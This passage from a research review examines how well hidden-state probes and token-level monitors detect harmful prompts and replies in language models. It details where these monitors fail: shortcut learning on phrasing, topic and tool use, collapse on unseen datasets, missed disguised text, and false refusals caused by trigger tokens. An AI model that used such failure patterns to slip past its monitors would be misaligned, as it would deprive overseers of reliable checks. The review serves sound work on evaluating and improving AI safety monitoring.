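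Tsatsos made that comparison on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. It contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe prompts with similar words, such as "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos trained linear probes on four base models, using the average state of the last eight prompt tokens, and tested them only on types of prompt absent from training. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. The probes were therefore using information beyond trigger words, perhaps because their training data had similar alarming words in both classes.

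Much of the advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, a collection of toxic requests and safe requests that sound harmful. The XSTest-trained probes scored 0.75, 0.67, 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the safe requests that sound harmful and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to how harmful a request sounds, and describes this as a partial reproduction of Wang and colleagues' negative result.

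Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found even less advantage for hidden-state monitors in a larger comparison. They tested 15 instruction-tuned models on requests with new wording, persuasive framing or jailbreak-style wrappers. One monitor, Latent Guard, compares a hidden state with the average harmful and harmless states at every layer. At the last token of the user's request, a TF-IDF classifier ranked requests by harm better than the original Latent Guard in every model. Linear and MLP probes only matched classifiers that used sentence embeddings, which a separate, much smaller model computes from the text.

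Monitors did better at the last token before the reply, where they caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with the 32% that the models themselves refused at the same false-alarm rate. But Mishra and colleagues found that this gain tracked whether each model would refuse. A probe can thus depend on whether the model is about to refuse, rather than on harm or surface form, and it will then miss harmful requests that the model would answer.

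### Prompts that keep the form and lose the harm

Comparing scores can't show which features a probe uses, so Wang and colleagues also edited the prompts. They had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in each malicious prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original malicious prompts plus Alpaca or Dolly, then tested them on the "cleaned" prompts, which should count as benign.

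Across three models, four malicious datasets and two benign datasets, the probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the cleaned prompts as benign and flagged the rest.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the instructional phrasing. Accuracy recovered almost completely. The table shows the results for probes that used Alpaca as their benign data.

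| Model | Malicious dataset | Accuracy on original data | Cleaned prompts called benign | Cleaned and paraphrased prompts called benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
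| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The paper is unclear about which label counts as correct for the cleaned prompts. At one point it predicts that a probe that had learned to detect harm would score much lower on them, which makes sense only if the correct label is still "malicious". In that case, the low scores would be a good sign, because they would mean the probe classified most cleaned prompts as benign. But the later discussion treats "benign" as the correct label, and the recovery after paraphrasing is hard to explain otherwise.

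The choice of classifier made little difference. On Gemma-3-4b, logistic regression and an MLP with 100 hidden units matched the SVM's 99.0% on familiar data, and all three fell to roughly 23–30% on cleaned prompts. After paraphrasing, the MLP recovered to 90.2% and the SVM to 82.7%.

In the last test, Wang and colleagues ran the probes on the safe half of XSTest and got false-alarm rates of 40% to 80%. They take this as evidence that the probes respond to trigger words as well as to instructional phrasing. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models fine-tuned to resist prompt attacks, where inserting a single trigger token can raise false refusals by up to 50%.

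Wang and colleagues also plot the hidden states using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most. Malicious prompts and their cleaned versions fall in the same region, while prompts from unfamiliar datasets form separate clusters. This supports the idea that form accounts for much of the variation between prompts. The states could still encode harm along a direction in which they vary little overall, and a trained probe could detect it.

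### Harm and form arrive together in the training data

A toy model shows what these results can establish. Neither the model nor the argument from it comes from *False Sense of Security*. Suppose a probe's score depends on two features. $x_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 otherwise, and $x_{\text{form}}$ is 1 for a prompt phrased like the malicious training set and 0 otherwise:

$$z = a\,x_{\text{harm}} + b\,x_{\text{form}} + c$$

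The two features always have the same value in the training data. Any $a$ and $b$ with the same sum give the same training scores, so the examples alone can't determine how much weight belongs to harm. Suppose the probe learns $a = 0.5$, $b = 1.5$ and $c = -1$, and flags a prompt when $z$ is above zero.

| Prompt | Harm | Form | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious training set | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Flagged |
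| Alpaca | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | Passed |
| Cleaned | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Flagged, wrongly |
| Cleaned and paraphrased | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | Passed |
| New harmful dataset | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | Passed, wrongly |

Like the real probes, this probe is perfect on its training data, misses harmful prompts from a new dataset, flags prompts whose harmful content has been removed, and recovers after paraphrasing. But a quarter of its weight is on harm, so removing the harm from a prompt lowers the prompt's score by 0.5, and harmful prompts from the new dataset still score above harmless ones.

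The experiments therefore rule out a probe that responds only to harm, but not one that responds to both harm and form. It would help to measure how much each prompt's score changes when GPT-4o cleans it, since Wang and colleagues report only verdicts, and how often the probes flag paraphrased prompts that are still harmful. If the probes did not flag those prompts either, the recovery after paraphrasing would show only that they do not flag anything with unfamiliar phrasing.

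The ForbiddenQuestions probes may have near-zero recall because they learned to tell questions from instructions. Their malicious examples are questions, as the dataset's name suggests, while the Alpaca examples are instructions. A probe could do very well by using that difference alone, and it would then classify AdvBench's harmful instructions as benign. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by running the same probes on harmless questions. Wang and colleagues had two suitable datasets, SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions, but the only harmless data in their cross-dataset table come from Dolly, another instruction collection.

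### Low recall or lost ranking?

HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy on it is recall at the threshold the probe learned on other data. Recall can fall sharply even when the ranking doesn't change, as in the earlier example where every score fell by two. We therefore cannot tell from a recall of 0.5% whether the probe still ranks harmful prompts above benign ones.

The Dolly results narrow this down slightly. Call the recall on HarmBench $t$ and the false-alarm rate on Dolly $f$. Together they give one point on the curve that plots recall against false alarms as the threshold moves, and AUROC is the area under that curve. Since the curve can't go down as the threshold is loosened, one point sets limits on the area:

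$$t(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-t)$$

For the Llama-3.1-70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions, $t$ is 0.005 and $f$ is 0.054. From the published figures, the AUROC for HarmBench against Dolly could therefore be anywhere from 0.005 (an almost completely reversed ranking) to 0.946 (a fairly good one).

The ranking does seem to have suffered, though. In 9 of the 14 model and training-set combinations, the probe flagged harmless Dolly prompts more often than harmful HarmBench prompts. A uniform drop in scores wouldn't explain that on its own, since it would reduce both rates without changing the order of the prompts. Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC, but if both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, it would be about 0.25 for the Llama-3.1-70B probe above and about 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B trained on BeaverTailsEval.

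*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) is the closest thing to a published reply to *False Sense of Security*. It directly measures how well probes rank harmful prompts above benign ones, scoring the harmful prompts of each unseen dataset against one shared pool of benign prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, ordinary last-token probes reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on HarmBench and about 0.98 on AdvBench. But at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, they caught only 17% to 31% of the HarmBench prompts and 21% to 78% of the AdvBench prompts.

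David and Fomin trained probes on many datasets at once, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising a single source. These AUROCs therefore don't show that Wang and colleagues' probes kept their ranking.

### Pairs on the same topic

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) measured how well probes with narrow training data ranked prompts and how well they classified them. He fitted a difference-of-means probe on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts for each of five models. He chose the layer and threshold on another 200 prompts from the same two sources, setting the threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. The main test used 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and a similar structure, but one asked for something harmful and the other for legitimate work.

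The probes' AUROC was 0.996–0.999 on a broad test of AdvBench against safe XSTest prompts, but it fell to 0.70–0.86 on the matched pairs. The probes caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69–99% of the harmless ones, including 69 of 70 on Llama 3.1 8B.

Yet within a pair, the harmful request scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. We would expect this from the toy model if a probe had some weight on harm and much more on topic. The scores varied so much with topic that no single threshold worked well for all pairs. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 23% to 33%.

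The kind of mistake depended on the classifier. Schwarz trained logistic regression, a radial-basis SVM (which can draw curved boundaries) and a small MLP on the same hidden states. These classifiers raised fewer false alarms on the pairs but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. It's therefore risky to infer what a probe has learned from the kind of mistake it makes at one threshold.

Schwarz's results are also evidence against trigger words as a general explanation. His difference-of-means probes raised few false alarms on safe XSTest prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found false-alarm rates of 40% to 80%. The two studies differ in layer, token pooling, classifier and threshold, and no experiment shows which of these differences explains the gap. The low rate also doesn't prove that Schwarz's probes respond to the prompts' meaning. Many XSTest prompts are short questions, and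 a probe trained to recognise AdvBench's instructions might classify them as safe for that reason.

Probes trained on matched pairs could tell harmful requests from harmless ones in all three models where Schwarz tried this. The hidden states therefore contained usable information about which request was harmful, but probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had not learned to rely on it. Text classifiers trained on the same two datasets also did worse on the pairs, which again suggests that the training data was the problem. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, however, and although Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand, a probe trained on them could still have picked up regularities in how those models phrase harmless requests.

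### What the model can tell when asked directly

Finally, Wang and colleagues told three of the models to act as safety classifiers and answer "Yes" if a prompt was malicious and "No" if it wasn't. The models' accuracy was 96.5% to 99.8% on AdvBench and HarmBench and 99.8% to 100% on Alpaca and Dolly. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this knowledge.

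The high scores make it unlikely that HarmBench is simply mislabelled or too obscure for these models. But they don't show that a linear probe could have read the answer from the states that Wang and colleagues used. The model answers from the hidden state at the end of the classification prompt, after it has processed the instruction to classify. In that state, the answer is linearly readable almost by construction. The model chooses between "Yes" and "No" by comparing

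$$(u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})\cdot h$$

with zero, apart from a rescaling that doesn't change the sign. Here $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the weights that turn a last-layer state into a score for each word. Without the instruction to classify, the model has less reason to compute that answer, and the prompt's last token may hold it in another form or not at all.

The comparison also leaves out the hardest cases. Wang and colleagues report the models' direct answers for two harmful and two ordinary benign datasets, but not for the cleaned prompts or XSTest. Even a word-based classifier might do well on those four datasets. We therefore don't know how much better the models' judgement would be than the probes' on the prompts that caused the probes' false alarms.

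David and Fomin tested whether asking the model to classify a prompt changes how well a probe detects harmful prompts. They appended a short instruction to the user's prompt, asking the model to label the input "malicious" or "benign", and trained the probe on the last token of that instruction. On Llama, AUROC for unseen HarmBench prompts rose from 0.81 to 0.91. An instruction to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised it almost as much, to 0.90. Averaged over nine harmful datasets, the malicious/benign instruction added 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, where scores were already high.

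David and Fomin suggest that the benefit of the "A" and "B" labels counts against the trigger-word explanation, since the instruction that uses them contains no attack vocabulary. This rules out attack vocabulary in the instruction as the source of the improvement, but the probe could still be reacting to trigger words in the user's own prompt. They also acknowledge that their suffix is an instructional pattern, and they don't claim that the probe detects true harmfulness.

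Last-token probes may also transfer badly because the directions they learn differ between sources of attacks. David and Fomin computed a separate difference-of-means direction for each source on Gemma. Without a suffix, these directions were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.18, so a direction learned from one source would be little help in detecting attacks from another. With a classification suffix, the average cosine rose to 0.90. A direction averaged over all but one source then separated the remaining source from benign prompts with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74 without the suffix.

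Any suffix produced most of that gain, even an irrelevant sentence about the ocean. This suggests that the reading position mattered more than the request to classify. A suffix makes the probe read the same token every time, instead of whatever word or punctuation mark ends the prompt, and datasets may differ in how their prompts end. On Llama and Qwen, however, the directions transferred well even without a suffix, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96, so the varying final token can't be the main reason for the collapse in every model.

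## Does training on many datasets yield a probe that works on an unseen one?

Usually it does, though the probe performs worse than on the datasets it was trained on. Probes trained on many datasets reach average AUROCs of about 0.8 to 0.95 on unseen datasets, but results vary widely, and on some datasets the probes fail almost completely. All the results below concern hidden states from the prompt.

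### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The usual test is leave-one-dataset-out. With $K$ datasets, researchers set one aside, train a probe on the other $K-1$, and test it on the one they set aside. They then train a new probe with a different dataset held out, and continue until every dataset has been the test set once. The result for dataset $D_i$ is

$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\right)$$

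where $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is the probe trained on everything except $D_i$. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, borrowed the procedure from research on domain generalisation and applied it to classifiers of malicious prompts.

The simplest summary is the mean of the $K$ results. Some papers weight each dataset by its size, and others report a pooled AUROC, which puts the scores from all $K$ probes into one ranking. Pooling compares a harmful prompt scored by one probe with a benign prompt scored by another. If the probes' scores are on different scales, pooled AUROC can be low even when each probe ranks its own test set well.

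### What a random split hides

The more common test pools all the datasets and splits the prompts at random into training and test sets. Every test prompt then has similar prompts in the training data, and a probe can do well by detecting which dataset a prompt came from.

Fomin uses 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password. He merges two of them for the held-out test because they are so similar, which leaves 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. A linear classifier trained to identify a prompt's source dataset from layer-31 states in Llama-3.1-8B was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

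Suppose a classifier always recognises a prompt's source dataset but can't tell prompts within it apart, so it scores each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in that dataset. Given the published dataset sizes, it would label about 90% of prompts in Fomin's collection correctly and have an AUROC of about 0.97. It would have no basis for scoring prompts from an unseen dataset.

### How much performance drops

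Fomin trained logistic regression on four models' hidden states at the last token of the user's message. The table compares results from five-fold cross-validation with the pooled AUROC on held-out datasets. Cross-validation splits the pooled data randomly into fifths and tests on each in turn.

| Model | Random split | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
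| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The held-out figures for Gemma and Qwen may be slightly too high, because Fomin chose the layer and token position for each model based on accuracy on those same held-out datasets.

Results for single datasets vary much more than these averages. On Llama, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out, although both consist of harmful requests. InjecAgent hides malicious instructions in the results of an AI agent's tool calls. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of these attacks, and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

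Accuracy also fell on datasets that contain both classes, so single-class datasets don't fully explain the drop. On Jayavibhav, a prompt-injection dataset that is half malicious, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other examples from the dataset and 69.1% when it had not. On SafeGuard, which also contains both classes, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

### Is source recognition the cause?

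Fomin looked for features that depended on particular datasets. He used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features out of a very large set, with the aim of making each feature easier to interpret. He then trained a linear probe on these features and measured how much of each feature's weight survived when a dataset was left out:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

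Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full probe, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. An $r_j$ near 1 means that the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if $r_j$ is below 0.5. By that definition, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama were shortcuts, as were 44% in Gemma. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cutoff, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7.

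Removing Llama's 14 shortcut features changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcut features cause the gap.

In another experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the hidden state that best told datasets apart. Held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points, with a rise of 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of attacks hidden in emails, and a fall of 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. If source and harm were stored separately, removing the dataset directions should have helped the probe on unseen data, so some of them seem to help identify attacks too. None of the seven corrections he tried, including reweighting the datasets and training against a dataset classifier, improved held-out accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

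### Which datasets fall furthest

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, ran a larger version of the test, with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. They compared five probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B. Two are linear, one using the last token of the user's message and the other the average of the last 16 tokens. The remaining three use the whole message and combine its tokens by averaging, learned attention weights, or maximum scores.

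| Probe | Mean AUROC, 7 datasets | Pooled AUROC, 7 datasets | Accuracy, all 29 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Linear, last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| MLP, averaged | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Attention | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| Maximum | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

Only seven datasets can be used to compute AUROC, which needs both harmful and benign examples. Nine of the others contain only malicious prompts and thirteen only benign ones, so they give only recall and false-alarm rates, respectively, at a fixed threshold. One of the seven, AgentDojo, is 99% malicious, with only about 50 benign prompts out of 5,000.

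In David and colleagues' study, the last-token linear probe fell from an AUROC of 0.998 on familiar data to a mean of 0.814 on unseen datasets, a loss of 18 points. They compare the 0.998 with the best mean on unseen datasets, 0.918, which makes the loss look like 8 points, but that mean came from a different probe, the attention probe. Part of the linear probe's loss may come from the change of measure. The familiar score pools all the datasets, so a probe can raise it by recognising which dataset an example came from, which can't help when the AUROC is calculated within one dataset.

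The next table shows accuracy on some of the held-out datasets at a threshold of 0.5.

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Linear, last token | Range over five probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen-MT | Benign conversations with tool use | 0.4% | 0.0–2.9% |
| xLAM | Benign tool calls | 7.3% | 0.2–99.9% |
| AgentDojo | Almost all attacks on agents | 21.7% | 21.7–84.0% |
| BIPIA | Mostly attacks in emails, code and tables | 40.4% | 32.9–58.5% |
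| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 43.0% | 43.0–68.2% |
| LLMail | Attacks in emails | 79.0% | 22.4–79.0% |
| InjecAgent | Attacks in tool results | 100.0% | 6.6–100.0% |
| SafeGuard | Mixed prompts | 97.5% | 94.4–97.5% |
| Dolly | Benign instructions | 99.8% | 99.8–99.9% |

The worst case is APIGen-MT, where all five probes wrongly flagged at least 97% of harmless conversations. David and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the scale of the scores on unfamiliar text. Alternatively, the probes may have learned to treat tool use as a sign of attack, since InjecAgent and AgentDojo supply many of the training examples that involve tools. The linear probe's results fit this explanation. It caught every attack in InjecAgent but also flagged about 93% of the harmless tool calls in xLAM, so its perfect recall is weak evidence that it can recognise an attack.

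Not all the failures come from a badly placed threshold. On the seven mixed datasets, David and colleagues also reset the threshold for each dataset to allow a 1% false-alarm rate. The linear probe then caught an average of 38.9% of malicious prompts, compared with 97.4% on familiar data. Its recall ranged from 93.5% on SafeGuard to 0.5% on AgentDojo.

### Holding out one of seven safety benchmarks

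Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, applied the same test to a narrower task. Their seven benchmarks all concern whether a prompt is safe, and none include the tool-based attacks that proved so difficult above. They tested nine models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters, reading the hidden state at the last prompt token in every layer.

Their probe measures which side of the safe–unsafe boundary a state lies on at each layer, and how far from it. It does this in three ways, using the distance to each class's mean, the distance to nearby training examples, and a fitted linear boundary. It then reduces the results to 39 numbers, such as the lowest margin and the share of layers where the state is on the unsafe side, and passes them to logistic regression. The table compares this probe with three simpler ones.

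| Probe | Familiar benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| Class-mean directions, all layers | 0.911 | 0.889 |
| Fitted linear boundaries, all layers | 0.954 | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 |

The class-mean probe was the weakest on familiar data but lost only about two points on unseen benchmarks, while the single-layer probe lost ten. These losses are approximate because the score on familiar data again pools all the benchmarks, while the score on unseen data is an average across them.

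Sim and Park suggest that fitted boundaries rely on details of the training mixture, whereas the difference between class means is cruder and more stable. To check this, they measured how well each method separated the classes at a given layer, using a quantity that equals $d'/\sqrt{2}$ when both classes have the same spread. When each of the three hardest benchmarks was held out in turn, average separation fell from 2.80 on the training data to 0.85 on the unseen benchmark for fitted boundaries, and from 1.06 to 0.95 for class-mean directions. This comparison exaggerates the effect of moving to a new benchmark, because the starting values come from the same examples used for fitting. A fitted boundary can overfit those examples and do worse even on new prompts from the same benchmarks. The AUROC table avoids this problem and also shows a smaller loss for class means than for fitted boundaries.

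The class-mean probe didn't outperform the best single-layer probe on every dataset. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, the class-mean probe scored 0.877 and the best single-layer probe 0.751. On BeaverTails, the class-mean probe scored 0.733, slightly below the single-layer probe's 0.754, and no method exceeded 0.77.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt

David and Fomin changed the text that the model reads, rather than the probe, by appending the instructions described earlier. After the probe has read its token, the system discards the instruction and generates the reply from the original prompt, so the instruction doesn't affect the reply.

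David and Fomin test probes on 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts. They use a shared pool of benign prompts to compute an AUROC for all nine, but this mostly measures whether a probe can tell attacks from ordinary chat. The scores also come from differently trained probes, so David and Fomin trust the gains more than the absolute values.

The table averages their published results over the nine datasets. "A/B" is the instruction with meaningless labels, and "named" is the instruction with the labels "malicious" and "benign".

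| Model | AUROC: none | A/B | Named | Recall at 1% false alarms: none | A/B | Named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.934 | 0.936 | 30.9% | 22.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 30.2% | 34.4% | 34.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.949 | 17.8% | 35.3% | 42.0% |

The two instructions improved AUROC about equally, but on Llama and Gemma the one with named labels was clearly better for a monitor that must raise few false alarms. On Llama, the A/B instruction raised AUROC by almost four points but lowered recall at a low false-alarm rate by more than eight. Even with the named labels, the probes missed at least half of the malicious prompts at that rate.

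The effect of a neutral addition is less clear. David and colleagues found that a generic 30-token suffix raised the linear probe's recall on Llama from 38.9% to 47.2% across their seven mixed datasets. In David and Fomin's test, an instruction to read the message carefully lowered Llama's recall by 9.1 points. The wording, datasets and benign examples all differed between the two tests, so we can't tell which of them reversed the effect.

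### Does broad training explain the smaller loss?

The fall in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912 is not directly comparable with the much larger drop that Wang and colleagues reported after training on one malicious and one benign dataset, because they measured recall at a fixed threshold. The table puts both kinds of training on the same scale, using last-layer probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure in the bottom two rows comes from a separate probe, trained without the dataset it was tested on.

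| Training data | HarmBench recall | AdvBench recall | False alarms on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Wang and colleagues: ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca | 7.5% | – | 5.8% |
| Fomin: 16 other datasets | 42.8% | 90.8% | 0.4% |
| David and colleagues: 28 other datasets, linear probe | 43.0% | 96.0% | 0.2% |

The broadly trained probes caught more harmful prompts and raised far fewer false alarms on Dolly, but they still missed more than half of the HarmBench prompts.

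The studies differed in more than the number of datasets. Wang and colleagues used up to 500 prompts from each of two datasets, while Fomin, and David and colleagues, used around 100,000 or more in total. The larger collections also included datasets similar to the test data. When AdvBench was held out, HarmBench remained in training, and vice versa. Fomin tested how much this mattered by removing both at once, and recall across the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. That isn't far above the 29.0% and 41.7% that Wang and colleagues got from BeaverTailsEval, although Wang's probe also raised many more false alarms on Dolly.

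Broad training therefore seems to help, but much of the benefit may come from training data that resembles the unseen dataset. Measuring the effect of variety alone would require training probes on the same total number of prompts from two, five or twenty datasets, none of them closely resembling the test set.

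## Do monitors that read generated tokens carry over to new harm data?

Monitors that read generated tokens still detect some harm in datasets they weren't trained on, but they do clearly worse than on familiar data in the studies that allow the comparison. Only three of the studies below test this directly, which is far less evidence than exists for monitors that read prompts.

### Why results from prompts may not apply

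A model can refuse a harmful request, so a harmful prompt may not lead to a harmful reply. The hidden state at a generated token also depends on the words of the reply so far, which don't exist when the prompt ends.

Even within a prompt, states a few tokens apart can carry different information. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the states at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. A few fixed tokens between the two mark the end of the user's turn. Removing them lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench's harmful instructions from 96% to 58.9% in Llama3-8B, from 100% to 85.3% in Llama2-7B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2-7B. Refusal therefore seems to be determined partly while the models process those tokens.

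To find out what each position encodes, Zhao and colleagues ran a clustering test. At every layer, they averaged the states of harmful instructions that the model refused, and separately those of harmless instructions that it accepted. In these examples harm and refusal always occur together, so the two averages can't show which of them a position encodes. The model's mistakes can. Zhao and colleagues took harmful instructions that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, and scored each state $h$ by

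$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, so a positive $s$ means the state lies closer to the refused harmful instructions.

At the last token of the instruction, the model's mistakes grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. Harmful instructions were closer to the average for refused harmful instructions even when the model had accepted them. At the last token of the prompt, the mistakes grouped by whether the model had refused, and accepted harmful instructions were closer to accepted harmless ones. This second pattern appeared from the early layers on in Llama3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama2. The published scores are averages over each group of mistakes, so they don't show how often a single prompt would be closer to the expected group.

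Zhao and colleagues also changed the states directly. After harmless instructions, they added a question that the models normally answer "No", such as whether the prompt could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction (the difference of class means at the instruction's last token) to the states tended to change the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction tended to leave it at "No".

Both positions are in the prompt, so these experiments don't establish what a reply token encodes, but they give a reason to expect that probes fitted at different positions detect different things. Output monitors could also learn a shortcut. If most safe replies in the training data are refusals, a probe can score well by recognising refusals, and it would then have little basis for judging a harmless answer that does what the user asked.

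### From one Chinese dataset to two other benchmarks

In *Stop Early, Spend Less*, Shu, Li and Xue trained their probe only on Zhuyi, their Chinese dataset. They then ran it during live generation on prompts from Zhuyi and from two benchmarks it had not trained on, BeaverTails (in English) and CSSBench (adversarial patterns specific to Chinese). The monitored model wrote replies of up to 1,024 tokens, so the probe read the hidden states of tokens the model had generated.

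They first ran the probe with the alarm effectively switched off, recorded every token's score, and used Qwen3Guard to label the replies. They then tested about 20,000 combinations of aggregation rule, trigger rule, threshold and other settings on the recorded scores, and kept the one with the highest F1 on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Language | F1 against the guard's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuyi | Chinese | 0.899 |
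| BeaverTails | English | 0.750 |
| CSSBench | Chinese | 0.792 |

The probe was not trained on BeaverTails or CSSBench, but Shu and colleagues chose its trigger settings using the same replies they used to compute each score. The table therefore gives the best this probe could do with any of the settings tried. A monitor moved to a new dataset without retuning could do much worse, and this one did on BeaverTails.

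The 15-point loss on BeaverTails also can't be attributed to the new dataset alone, because the language is new too. Shu and colleagues mention English coverage as future work but don't list this problem among their limitations. F1 still fell by 11 points on CSSBench, which is in Chinese, so a change of language can't be the only thing that lowers the probe's score.

Disguised text probably accounts for some of the loss on CSSBench. On finished Zhuyi texts, F1 was between 0.92 and 0.97 for categories such as harmful misinformation and role-play jailbreaks but lower for disguised text. During live generation, the probe didn't interrupt about 8% of unsafe Zhuyi replies early, and most of these were in the disguised-text categories. Shu and colleagues explain that the unsafe content in such replies becomes clear only near the end. They suggest adding a character-level probe, which would make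 sense if the disguise changes the tokens that the model receives.

But these category scores are weak evidence of generalisation to new kinds of harm, because Zhuyi's training data covers the same categories. A direct test would be to leave out a category such as self-harm, train on the other 48 and measure recall on the missing one.

On all three benchmarks, reading every second token gave an F1 within one point of reading every token. Reading every fifth token lowered F1 by another 3.6 points on Zhuyi, 6.4 on BeaverTails and 1.8 on CSSBench, and reading every hundredth token reduced recall to between 0.19 and 0.27. Unsafe passages in these replies run to about 10 to 100 tokens, so a monitor that reads few tokens can miss one entirely. Shu and colleagues retuned the trigger for each interval, so only the interval carried over, not a complete configuration.

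They acknowledge that all their reported numbers come from one model, that they tuned thresholds separately for each dataset, and that they didn't test attackers who know about the probe and try to evade it.

### Following a reply as it drifts towards harm

*AERIC* is about harm that no single phrase reveals, such as a polite reply that gradually turns into unsafe medical advice. Its monitor takes the current token's hidden state from the eighth-to-last layer, about 80% of the way through Qwen3-8B, and compresses it to 128 numbers. Three small linear classifiers, or heads, then score those numbers.

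The hazard head predicts whether harm is about to begin. If the harmful part of a training reply starts at token $o$, the label at token $t$ is

$$z_t = \mathbb{1}[\,0 \le o - t \le H\,]$$

which is 1 when the harm starts within the next $H$ tokens and 0 otherwise. The support head gives a high score to safe, supportive or calming replies, so that emotional language alone doesn't raise an alarm. The residual head works on $\delta_t = h_t - p$, where $p$ summarises the prompt's hidden states. It trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, with the loss

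$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - r(\delta^{\text{unsafe}}) + r(\delta^{\text{safe}})\big)$$

The loss reaches zero once the unsafe reply scores at least one point higher than the safe one. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the head can't use the topic of the request to distinguish them. The pairs are therefore the output equivalent of the matched requests that worked well for prompt probes.

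The monitor adds the scores of the three heads and smooths the total over time:

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t, \qquad m_t = 0.3\,g_t + 0.7\,m_{t-1}$$

Here $f_t$, $c_t$ and $r_t$ are the hazard, support and residual scores, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights, and an alarm sounds when $m_t$ reaches a threshold.

The training set has only 1,024 examples from FineHarm, a collection of 29,000 prompt–response pairs for which *From Judgment to Interference* provides token-level labels. The residual head uses 1,024 safe and 1,024 unsafe replies from Anthropic's HH data, covering 981 shared prompts. The support head also trains on safe English text from advice-oriented sources.

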